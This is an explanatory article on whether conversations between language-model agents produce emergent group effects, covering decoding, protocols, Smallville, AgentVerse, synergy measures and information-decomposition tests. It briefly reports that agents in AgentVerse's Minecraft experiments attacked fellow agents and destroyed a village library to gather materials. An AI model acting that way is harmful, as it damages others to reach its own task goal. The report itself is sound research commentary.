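# Emergent Behaviour in Conversations Between Language Models

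## What is a conversation between language models?

A conversation between language models is an exchange in which the text one model writes becomes part of the text another reads. An ordinary computer program passes messages between the models. The participants can be copies of one model or models from different companies, and they may be working on a maths problem, playing a game, writing software or chatting. Researchers call each participant an *agent*, meaning a language model with a set of instructions whose output can reach other agents.

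Since 2023, researchers have reported groups of agents that seem to do more than their members would do alone. Information spreads through the group, agents form plans that no programmer wrote, and the group sometimes completes tasks that a single agent fails. It is harder to tell whether the conversation causes these effects. A language model's answers vary even when it works alone, and its instructions shape much of what it writes, so part of an apparent group effect may come from chance or from the instructions.

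### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given some text, the model computes a score for every token on the list, with higher scores for more likely continuations. A separate step, decoding, converts the scores into probabilities and selects one token. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this process a hundred or more times produces a paragraph, without the model ever selecting the paragraph as a whole.

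Usually the selection is a random draw, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much the draw favours the top candidates. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature exaggerates the gaps between scores and a high one levels them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service agent has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. To keep things simple, they treat each step as a single token.

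| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature changes only how likely the model is to draw a candidate below the top one, not what the model has learned.

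This is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers. At temperature 1, two runs of the toy agent would pick the same next step only about 47% of the time. The difference then tends to grow, because each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next scores. If one run starts by looking up the order and another starts by escalating the case, they continue from different texts and may end with different outcomes for the customer. When two agents are talking, the difference also passes from one to the other.

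At a temperature of zero, the program skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. On a single well-controlled computer, this produces identical answers each time. On commercial services, answers can still vary because the servers process many customers' requests in one batch. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a change in the batch can slightly change how the numbers round. If two tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their order, and everything after that token may differ. Fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't prevent this, because it repeats the draws without controlling the conditions on the server. Experimenters therefore need many complete conversations, or *runs*, before they can tell an effect from chance.

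### What an agent receives

A model's *context* is the text it has in front of it when it starts to write, and Barolo stresses that this text is all the model can "see". The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so to continue a conversation it must be given the earlier messages again every time. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

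The harness normally starts the context with a *system prompt*, in which the developer tells the model what role to play and what rules to follow. Everything else comes after it, including the words of other agents. One agent receives another's words only when the harness copies them into its context.

In an invented example, two agents run on the same model. The first agent's system prompt reads "You are Ana. Be blunt. Answer in one short sentence." The second's reads "You are Ben. Be cautious. Say what you do not know before you give advice." Both are asked what a town should do about a crack in its footbridge.

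On the first call, the model receives Ana's system prompt and the question. It writes "Close it today."

For the second call, the harness builds a new context from Ben's system prompt, the question and the line "Ana: Close it today." It leaves out Ana's system prompt, which contains the instruction to be blunt, so her three-word reply is the only sign of her character in Ben's context. The model writes "I do not know how deep the crack goes. Put up a barrier and have an engineer look at it first."

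On the third call, the model receives Ana's system prompt again, along with the question, Ana's first message and Ben's reply. It writes "Fine, barrier now, engineer tonight."

Mechanically, one model ran three times on three different texts, though it would be natural to say that Ben changed Ana's mind. The third call would have received exactly the same input if a researcher had typed Ben's reply by hand. If the first draw had produced "Repair" instead of "Close", both later calls would have received different input.

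Working systems put more into the context, but the principle is the same. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) prints the prompts behind a simulated town whose residents are agents. When the agent John greets his son Eddy, the prompt for Eddy's answer contains a summary of Eddy's character, the date and time, what Eddy is doing, and a summary of his memories of John. John's greeting follows, labelled as dialogue history, and the prompt ends with the question of how Eddy would respond.

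### What makes agents differ

The easiest way to get different agents is to write different prompts for one model. A prompt can assign a *persona*, meaning an identity such as a name, an occupation, a character or a set of values. It can also assign a *style*, which affects only the tone, length, bluntness and vocabulary of the agent's writing. Ana and Ben differ mainly in style. The residents of the simulated town have full personas, each a paragraph long; John's covers his pharmacy, his family and his opinion of the neighbours. In some systems, the model also writes the personas. In the experiments in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a Llama 3 model first generated personas to suit the task and then played all of them.

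Agents of this kind share one set of weights, the learned numbers that store the model's knowledge. Different personas may bring out different parts of that knowledge, but unless the prompts contain facts, a message between these agents can't add knowledge that the shared model lacks. It can add a line of reasoning that the other agent could have produced but didn't.

Agents that run on different underlying models can differ more deeply, since the models learned from different data and make different mistakes. Kaesberg describes an earlier system, ReConcile, that ran each agent on a different model and clearly beat its baseline, while discussions among copies of one model had shown smaller gains. He suggests that several models together have broader knowledge. But the comparison is rough, because the results come from separate studies with different designs.

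Finally, one agent's context may hold private information, such as a document, a memory, or the output of a tool that the others cannot use. Conversation can then help simply by passing facts from an agent that has them to one that does not. Experiments often combine these differences. The town's residents all ran on one model but had different personas and different private information, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced a given result.

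### Who speaks when

The *protocol* of an exchange is the set of rules for who writes when, who reads what, how many rounds there are and how the result is reached. Most of the research uses one of four types of protocol.

| Protocol | Who writes when | Who reads what | What counts as the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | Agents take turns, or talk when they meet | Each participant reads the conversation so far | Whatever the agents wrote or did |
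| Debate | All answer a question, then revise over several rounds | Each reads the others' answers | A vote or an agreement on the final answers |
| Central coordinator | One agent hands out work and the others report back | The coordinator reads everything, the others mainly what it sends them | The coordinator's decision |
| Pairwise game | Two agents from a larger group meet and each picks a move, then new pairs form | Each learns its partner's move and its own score | The pattern of moves across the group |

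Names for these arrangements vary between studies. In his thesis, Kaesberg uses "collective refinement" for what most researchers call debate, and "debate" for an arrangement with a moderator. He also describes a "relay", in which each agent reads only the message just before its own, so an early remark can reach later speakers only if another agent repeats it.

How a group settles on an answer can matter as much as its discussion. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, Kaesberg's groups scored 55.2 on murder-mystery puzzles when the agents voted at the end, and 27.8 when the discussion stopped as soon as a majority agreed. On a test of general knowledge, groups using the same two rules scored 53.3 and 53.2 respectively. The voting groups also had to talk for at least three rounds, while most of the majority groups stopped after one, so the gap on the puzzles cannot be attributed to the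 decision rule alone.

### Where the claim of a group effect came from

Two projects from 2023 did much to spread the idea that groups of agents amount to more than their members. The earlier one was Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues. Its 25 residents, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo, lived there for two simulated days. At the start, only Isabella knew of her plan for a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam knew of his plan to run for mayor. After two days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. Of the 12 agents besides Isabella who knew about the party, five turned up at the right place and time. The share of possible pairs in which both agents knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. The researchers described such behaviour as "emergent rather than pre-programmed".

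The spread of the news is well documented. For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in its memory where it had heard. The evidence for coordination is weaker. The researchers had written the intention to hold a party into Isabella's memory, and when one guest, Maria, invited another, she was acting on a crush they had written into her description. The counts come from a single simulation, and the researchers did not run a comparison in which the agents could not talk. Park and colleagues also noticed that the residents were too agreeable, probably because models are trained to follow instructions. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, even ones that didn't suit her, and agents that seldom refuse anything may look well coordinated for that reason alone.

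Smallville became a standard test environment. *Infected Smallville* (2025) ran the town on the newer GPT-4.1-mini, again with 25 agents, and used the same party to study how the threat of disease affects social life.

*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes its group of expert agents as a "greater-than-the-sum-of-its-parts system". A recruiting agent reads the task and writes descriptions of suitable experts. Agents given those descriptions discuss the task and carry out what they decide. An evaluating agent then checks the outcome and, if it finds fault, sends comments back to the recruiter for another round. To measure what the discussion added, the researchers compared this group with a "solo" version, which kept the recruiting and evaluation but had only one agent at the discussion stage.

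The group's gains over a solo agent were small and uneven. On a coding test, the group raised the score from 87.2 to 89.0 with GPT-4 and from 74.4 to 75.6 with GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the seven other comparisons, which covered conversation, creative writing, mathematics and logic puzzles, the group did better in four and worse in three. Mathematics scores fell with both models, from 82.4 to 80.8 with GPT-3.5-turbo and from 96.0 to 95.2 with GPT-4. Chen and colleagues traced roughly a tenth of the mathematical errors to GPT-3.5-turbo agents that began with a correct answer and gave it up after another agent's mistaken criticism.

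The results were more striking on ten tasks that required several tools, such as a web browser and a code interpreter. The group completed nine, and a single agent completed three. But the single agent had a simpler design without the recruiter or the evaluator, and in six of its seven failures it stopped before meeting all the requirements. The evaluator's job is to catch unfinished work, so the difference reflects the benefits of both working in a group and having a checking step.

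Chen and colleagues also watched agents work together in the video game Minecraft and reported what they called emergent behaviours. Agents that had finished their work offered to help a slower one. An agent that had wandered off task returned to it after the others criticised it. Some agents attacked fellow agents or destroyed a village library to get materials. The researchers described selected episodes and did not report how often each behaviour occurred or test whether an agent working alone would do something similar.

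Today's models are far more capable than the ones both projects used, but the comparison the projects left open is still the one that matters. It would run the same agents with the same prompts but no messages between them, enough times to show how much the outcome varies by chance. The dispute is about whether conversation produces something in a group that the prompts and random draws would not have produced anyway, and whether it matters if the agents differ.

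## What would make the outcome of a conversation emergent?

Researchers call the outcome of a conversation emergent for at least four reasons: nobody could have worked it out without running the agents, the group did better than its members, the agents did something together that none of them does alone, or the group as a whole carries information that its members lack. A conversation can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

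A group that never talks makes a good test case, because nothing it achieves can come from conversation. Suppose five agents answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each agent is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one agent's error on a question doesn't make another's more likely. They send no messages. A program counts the answers and takes the majority, which is right whenever at least three agents are. The probability of that is

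10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five agents are right. The group gets about 68% of the questions right, eight points more than any of its members, although nobody spoke.

Voting improves accuracy because independent errors partly cancel out. If the five agents always gave the same answer, the vote would be right only 60% of the time. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so a real group usually gains less than eight points, and experimenters have to measure the gain instead of calculating it.

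### Weak and strong emergence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, an emergent feature depends on a system's parts but is, in some sense, autonomous from them. A tornado consists of air and dust, yet people can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers disagree about how much autonomy emergence requires.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the level below. Conversations between language models offer no obvious candidates, because anyone with the models' weights, the prompts, the program that passes the messages and a record of every random draw could recompute the whole exchange word for word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that clear empirical evidence for strong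 emergence is lacking even outside computing.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) proposes a more modest definition. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of five live cells, grows and sheds smaller patterns for 1,103 steps before it settles down. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find this out was to run the simulation.

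The definition also covers systems that involve chance, because Bedau counts each chance event as an external condition. In a conversation, the random draws would be part of the input, along with the prompts.

The silent vote is not weakly emergent, because a line of arithmetic gives its 68% success rate. A conversation probably is weakly emergent, because nobody knows how to find the tenth message without generating the first nine. But the same is true of a paragraph that one agent writes alone, since each word depends on the words before it. Bedau thinks weak emergence is rampant in complex systems. Calling conversations between agents weakly emergent is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish what a group does from what a single model does.

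In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues for a stricter version in which the large-scale outcome must also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the full record can capture it. If a group of agents gradually comes to use the same name for an object, one sentence describes the result, even if only a simulation could have revealed it. A transcript with no pattern would not qualify, because no short description could capture it.

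Chalmers uses "weak emergence" differently, for phenomena that are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. This makes emergence depend on the observer. The 68% wouldn't surprise a statistician, but it may surprise a newcomer until they do the calculation. Under Bedau's definition, what people know makes no difference, and even a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to simulate the system.

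Surprise is an especially unreliable sign of emergence in language models, because observers rarely know everything in the prompts, let alone in the training data. In Smallville, the researchers wrote the Valentine's party into Isabella's memory, so someone who watched the party without having read that memory would find it more remarkable than they did. Anyone who reads enough transcripts will also find a strange one. A surprising conversation is a good reason to run an experiment, but isn't enough evidence of emergence on its own.

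### Doing better than the members

In an influential account from the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Ivan Steiner treated a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus its *process loss*. Mendez-Vazquez, Nembhard and Cabrera-Ríos (2020) list poor coordination, motivation and relations between members among the causes of this loss. A group can therefore outperform its average member and still fall well short of its potential.

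A group's potential performance depends on the task. According to *Task performance*, a set of university course notes, a group that averages its members' estimates should be more accurate than most of its members, because averaging reduces errors. If one member's correct answer is enough, the group should match its best member, provided it recognises who that is.

Many studies of human groups distinguish "weak synergy", where a group beats its average member, from "strong synergy", where it beats its best one. These terms are largely unrelated to weak and strong emergence. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (2014) defines group synergy as doing better than a simple combination of the members' separate efforts, and treats weak and strong synergy as its two types. The silent voters pass both comparisons but don't meet the general definition. As a group they score higher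 than their average member and, since all five are equally good, higher than their best, but their result is only a simple combination of separate efforts.

Researchers can isolate the effect of interaction by comparing a group that talks with a *nominal group*, a set of people who work alone and whose results the researcher combines afterwards. In a brainstorming study, for example, the researcher can pool the separate lists of ideas, delete the duplicates and compare the total with that of the talking group. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) explains that this benchmark allows for the extra labour in a group and for the chance that one member would have done just as well alone. Researchers can then attribute anything the talking group achieves beyond the benchmark to interaction.

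In one experiment, people solved puzzles in which they had to assign students to dormitory rooms under a list of constraints. Some 196 groups of three worked together over text chat, and 234 people worked alone. The groups found better solutions than a randomly chosen member of a nominal group, which is a set of three people who worked alone, but slightly worse ones than the member who had scored highest in an earlier round. Groups were as fast as the fastest individuals on the most complex puzzles, but not on simple ones. Whether the groups showed a gain or a loss therefore depended on the measure and the difficulty of the task.

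Choosing the best member based on its score in an earlier round also avoids mistaking luck for skill. If the five agents in the example took a test of 100 questions, luck alone would spread out their scores, and the top score would average about 66%. Picking the top scorer after the test would therefore overstate that agent's skill.

A more demanding standard is the *assembly bonus*, where a group outperforms every member and any combination of its members. Larry Michaelsen and colleagues seemed to have found one in 1989, when 215 of 222 student groups beat their best member on course tests. Tindale and Larson challenged this interpretation in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (1992) by looking at individual questions. If one student knows the answers to questions 1 to 6 and another knows 4 to 9, a group that gets 1 to 8 right beats both, though at least one of them already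 knew each answer. Michaelsen's groups never scored as high as they would have if they had gotten right every question that at least one member had answered correctly.

For the five agents, the possible baselines range from 60% to 99%.

| Baseline | Accuracy | What a talking group would show by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 60% | Nothing about conversation, since the silent vote also beats it |
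| Best member | 60% | Again nothing, since the silent vote beats this too |
| Majority vote on five separate answers | 68% | Talking, or the extra work it involved, helped more than counting votes |
| Majority vote on 15 separate answers | 79% | Three rounds of talk helped more than 15 independent attempts |
| At least one of five answers right | 99% | The group found answers that no member gave alone |

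The vote on 15 answers matters because five agents that each write in three rounds produce 15 answers. If they reached 76% by talking, they would beat the vote on five answers but lose to the vote on 15. Five coin tosses would include the right answer to a yes-or-no question 97% of the time, so most of the 99% reflects guessing, and agents that fall short of it have not necessarily done badly.

When agents differ in ability, the conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four different models, chosen from a pool including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, a majority vote without discussion scored 14%, the team after discussion 28% and its best member 29%. At least one member was right on 47.5% of the questions. Discussion did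 twice as well as the vote, but only about as well as the best member alone. The vote probably scored so low because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. A fair separate-answers baseline therefore needs a sensible rule for combining answers, which researchers should choose before they see the results.

### Doing something that no member does alone

Another criterion is novelty, meaning that a behaviour appears in groups but not in isolated agents. Some behaviours meet this criterion trivially. Only a group can split three votes to two, and only an agent with companions can offer to help a slower one, as agents did in AgentVerse's Minecraft experiments. Such cases are little evidence of emergence unless a single agent had a comparable opportunity and did not show the behaviour. To test offers of help, a researcher could show a single agent a message that a person wrote in advance as if from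 a struggling partner.

The silent vote fails this criterion because the majority answer is always one that several members gave. A talking group could pass by settling on an answer that none of its members would have given alone. To show that, researchers need to know what the members would have done alone over many attempts. Even if a behaviour never appears in 100 solo runs, its true rate could still be about 3%.

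Groups also have more chances to produce something rare. Suppose 2% of the messages a model writes contain an odd remark, whether or not it is talking to other agents. In a conversation where five agents each write ten messages, the chance of at least one such remark is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Comparing whole conversations with single replies would make this individual quirk look like a group behaviour. A fair comparison would set each conversation against 50 messages written alone.

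### Information that only the whole carries

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, object that researchers use phrases such as "greater than the sum of its parts" without any shared test. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries *synergy*, which is information about a relevant outcome that the parts provide together but no part provides alone. Suppose one agent knows whether Monday's temperature was high or low, another knows the same about Tuesday's, and each day was equally likely to be either, regardless of the other day. Neither agent alone can do better than chance at guessing whether the two days matched, but together they can work it out. Studies of human groups use the word "synergy" in a different sense.

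Whether the silent voters have synergy depends on how it is measured. A *bit* is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the questions in the example are of this kind, one agent's answer carries 0.029 bits about the truth, and two agents' answers together carry 0.057. A common convention takes the smaller of the two agents' contributions as the part they share. Here both are 0.029, so the remaining 0.028 bits count as synergy, even though the agents never spoke. But the two contributions add up to 0.058, slightly more than the 0.057 bits the answers carry together, so there is no synergy by a measure that compares the whole with the sum.

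Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that researchers must choose the parts, the target and the measure. They also propose tests that follow a group over time, but researchers can attribute a positive result to conversation only after comparing the group with agents that cannot talk.

### Emergent abilities of larger models

Researchers who study single models also often use the phrase "emergent abilities", but with another meaning. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues applied it to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Testing for those abilities means comparing models of different sizes, whereas testing for emergence in conversation means comparing copies of the same model that can read one another's messages with copies that can't. Evidence for one kind of emergence therefore has no direct bearing on the other.

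Riedl and Rosas note that the emergent abilities discussed in the debate over scaling can be artefacts of the evaluation metric, an argument that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023. Suppose a model must get five digits right to earn a point. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. The skill improved steadily, but the score makes it seem to appear from almost nothing. This kind of scoring can also exaggerate a group's gain.

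### Separating personas from conversation

None of these criteria isolates the effect of differences between the agents. Personas can change a group's result even if the agents never talk, for example by making their mistakes less alike. Conversation can also change the result even if all the agents have the same prompt. To test whether the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects, an experiment needs four versions of the group: with and without personas, each with and without conversation. The figures in this invented example are the accuracy of the group's final answer.

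| | Separate answers | Talking |
|---|---|---|
| No personas | 64% | 67% |
| Personas | 68% | 76% |

The *persona-by-conversation effect* is the gain from talking with personas minus the gain from talking without them:

(personas talking − personas separate) − (no personas talking − no personas separate)

The interaction effect here is (76 − 68) − (67 − 64), or 5 percentage points. Of the 12-point rise from the first version to the last, four points come from personas without talk, three from talk without personas, and the remaining five from the combination. An experimenter who ran only those two versions might credit the whole rise to a conversation among diverse characters. The interaction effect can also be negative, for instance if agents defend their assigned roles instead of taking the others' points into account.

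The four versions should use the same model, questions and rule for combining answers. Agents that talk usually write more than agents that answer separately, and the extra writing alone may improve their answers. If that benefit is the same with and without personas, it cancels out in the subtraction. The formula also works for outcomes other than accuracy, such as the number of distinct ideas or how often the agents end up agreeing.

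Even the sign of the effect can depend on the scale. Suppose talking raises accuracy from 50% to 60% without personas and from 90% to 96% with them. In percentage points, the effect is 6 − 10, or −4. But the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of 1.5 without personas and about 2.7 with them, so the effect is positive on that scale. Researchers should therefore choose the scale in advance. They also need many runs, because each of the four accuracy figures has its own chance error. If those errors are independent and equally large, the error in the effect is twice that of a single figure, and halving it takes four times as many runs of each version.

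## Can information theory detect a group that is more than its members?

Information theory can test whether a group carries information that its members lack. Researchers compare how much the agents' behaviour reveals about an outcome when taken together with how much each agent's behaviour reveals alone. This can detect synergy, but showing that conversation produced it requires a further comparison.

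### Mutual information

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x,y) is the probability that the values x and y occur together, p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities, and the sum runs over all combinations of values. If X and Y are unrelated, p(x,y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is too. If Y is a fair coin toss and X is a copy of the result, the mutual information is 1 bit.

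The silent voters fall in between. For them the formula gives 0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.029 bits per answer, the figure mentioned earlier.

Mutual information is symmetric and does not establish causation. Two agents that read the same prompt may give related answers, and so share mutual information, without communicating.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about a target Y. The sources might be two agents' answers, and the target the correct answer. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to split the information into four parts, now known as *partial information decomposition*:

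I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundancy, which either source provides by itself. U₁ and U₂ are the sources' unique contributions, and S is synergy, which only the two together provide. Each source provides its unique part plus the redundant part, so I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁ and I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂.

Two simple cases show the extremes. In the first, X₁ and X₂ are separate fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is their "exclusive or" (X₁ XOR X₂), which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. As with the two days' temperatures earlier, neither source alone helps to predict Y, but together they determine it, so the whole bit of information about Y is synergy.

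In the other case, X₁, X₂ and Y all record the same coin toss. Each source alone gives the full bit about Y, so the whole bit is redundancy.

| | From X₁ alone | From X₂ alone | From both | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁ XOR X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| X₁ = X₂ = Y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

Sevostianov and Feinerman (2024), in *Synergy as the failure of distributivity*, show that subtracting the two individual amounts of information from the joint amount always leaves synergy minus redundancy. A test that compares the whole with the sum of its parts therefore measures only the balance between the two, and can come out negative even when there is plenty of synergy.

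The XOR example, like that of the silent voters, involves no communication. Two people could toss the coins in separate buildings, and the synergy would still be a full bit, because it comes from the rule that defines Y. Groups of agents often have such a rule too, for instance when a program adds up their numbers or counts their votes. Conversation can also produce redundancy instead of synergy. If one agent tells another the right answer and both repeat it, the message has had a large effect, but their final answers are redundant. Neither the presence nor the absence of synergy is therefore enough to show whether talking had an effect.

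### Why the amounts depend on the measure

The decomposition has four unknowns but only three equations, so researchers must add a definition of one of the parts. Williams and Beer defined redundancy, using a measure called I_min. For each outcome of the target, I_min takes the smallest amount of information that any source gives about that outcome. It then averages these minimums over all outcomes. The simpler convention used for the silent voters, minimum mutual information (MMI), takes the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

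Critics soon objected to I_min, and *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a replacement. The standard counterexample uses two independent coin tosses, with the pair of results as the target. Intuitively, each coin provides one unique bit, because neither reveals anything about the other. But I_min gives one bit of redundancy, no unique information and one bit of synergy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains that I_min checks only whether the sources provide the same amount of information, rather than whether they provide the same information. MMI has the same flaw.

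Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. Some researchers even defend a degree of redundancy in the two-coin example, on the grounds that the target is really just one variable with four possible values. Nor can a cleverer measure satisfy everyone. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that three natural requirements conflict:

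- No part of the decomposition is negative.
- The information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other once the first is known.
- Relabelling the values of the variables changes nothing.

Ordinary mutual information meets all three requirements, but no decomposition can.

The number of parts also grows quickly with the number of sources, from four parts for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four. Researchers studying a group of ten agents therefore have to analyse pairs or triplets, or use summary scores.

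### A guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, applied these ideas to groups of agents. The agents played a number game that other researchers had designed for people. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, a program tells all the agents whether the total was too high or too low. Each agent sees its own past guesses and the feedback, but it doesn't see the others' guesses or know how many others there are.

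The game is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose ten agents need to reach 137. If they all make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of ten, so they keep swinging between 130 and 140. To win, they have to make different guesses, for example with seven agents guessing 14 and three guessing 13. A single agent that guessed the total directly could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine rounds by halving the range each time, so being a group is a handicap here. Riedl uses the game to test whether agents come to complement one another, and does not claim that groups outperform a single agent.

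Riedl began with 7,150 games played by GPT-4.1 agents, with 50 games for each combination of group size (3 to 15) and temperature (0 to 1). Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, while raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%. Random draws may help break the deadlock between identical agents, which would explain the temperature effect, but Riedl did not test this directly.

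The main experiment used ten GPT-4.1 agents at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain.** The prompt explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the range that was still possible.
- **Persona.** Each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who loves classical music. Riedl had GPT-4.1 write 20 characters and drew ten of them for each group.
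- **Theory of mind.** Agents received a character and were also told to think about what others might guess. The name comes from the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

The prompt in the theory-of-mind condition asked agents not only to consider whether others were "guessing higher or lower" but also to adapt their own guesses to "complement the group". Any agents that took complementary roles were therefore doing what the prompt had asked. The experiment also had no condition with this instruction but without personas, so it cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of combining it with a persona.

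Any differences in coordination between the three conditions did not lead to a significant difference in how many games the groups won.

### Three tests for synergy

Riedl measured each guess as its deviation from an equal share of the target. With a target of 137 and ten agents, an equal share is 13.7, so a guess of 14 has a deviation of 0.3. The sum of the deviations is the group's error. Riedl then sorted the numbers in each series into two categories, high and low, because short games contain too little data for finer distinctions. All three tests measure how well the current round predicts the next one.

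The *emergence-capacity test* looks at pairs of agents. If Xᵢ and Xⱼ are two agents' current deviations and T is the combination of their next ones, the decomposition is

I(Xᵢ,Xⱼ;T) = R + Uᵢ + Uⱼ + S

A group's score is the median of S over all pairs of agents (45 pairs for ten agents). Riedl measured redundancy mainly with I_min and repeated the analysis with MMI.

The *practical test* asks whether the whole group's error predicts its own future better than the members do. If V is the current error, V′ is the next one and Xₖ is the current deviation of agent k, the score is

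I(V;V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ;V′)

A positive score means that the total carries more information about the next total than the sum of the members' separate contributions. A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information once for every agent that has it. If ten identical agents alternate between two values in unison, the total predicts the next total perfectly, but so does each agent, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

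The *triplet test* measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much the third agent adds:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,Xⱼ,Xₖ;V′)

G₃ = I₃ − the information from the best pair among the three

If G₃ is zero, the best pair already provides everything that the triplet does.

### Shuffled data as a comparison

These scores tend to be too high even when there is no synergy. With few rounds, some combinations of guesses will by chance precede others more often than they would in the long run, and this looks like information. Suppose two agents guess high or low at random for 21 rounds, which gives 20 transitions. By a standard approximation, the pair's current state would appear to give 0.32 bits of information about the pair's next state, and each agent's state alone would appear to give 0.11 bits. With MMI, the emergence-capacity test would then give roughly 0.2 bits of synergy,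 although the true value is zero.

Riedl therefore compared each group with null models, made by shuffling the group's own data in one of two ways. A *row shuffle* swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. If agents A, B and C guessed 13, 14 and 14, the shuffled data might have B guessing 13. Each round's total stays the same, but any lasting role, such as A usually guessing low, disappears. A *column shuffle* keeps all the agents' guesses from a round together but reorders the rounds in short blocks, usually of two, which breaks up patterns that last longer than a block.

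Most of the main tests used the column shuffle, with 200 shuffled versions of each game. Each group's p-value is the share of shuffled versions that score at least as high as the real data. Subtracting the median shuffled score from the real score corrects for small-sample bias.

A null model rules out only explanations based on patterns that the shuffle preserves. Reordering rounds also disrupts each agent's own patterns from round to round, so a group can outscore its shuffled data without any agent responding to another. Suppose two unconnected agents each have a 90% chance of staying in the same category, high or low, from one round to the next. Under both I_min and MMI, they show 0.53 bits of synergy about their joint next state, because this is a noisy version of the two-coin problem. Shuffling in blocks of two lowers the figure to about 0.14 bits, so the real data would score clearly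 higher than the shuffled data, given enough rounds.

### What the tests found

On the practical test, about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a p-value below 0.05, slightly fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance if there were no effect. Yet when Riedl pooled all the p-values, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both results can be true because the pooled test uses every p-value, including those well above 0.05. Fisher's method, which Riedl used, adds up −2 ln p over all the groups. Without an effect, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the sum for 600 groups should be about 1,200. If every group had a p-value of 0.3, none would pass individually, but the sum would be about 1,445, and a sum that large would occur by chance about once in a million times. Many weak results in the same direction can add up to strong evidence that the real data differ from the shuffled data in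 some way.

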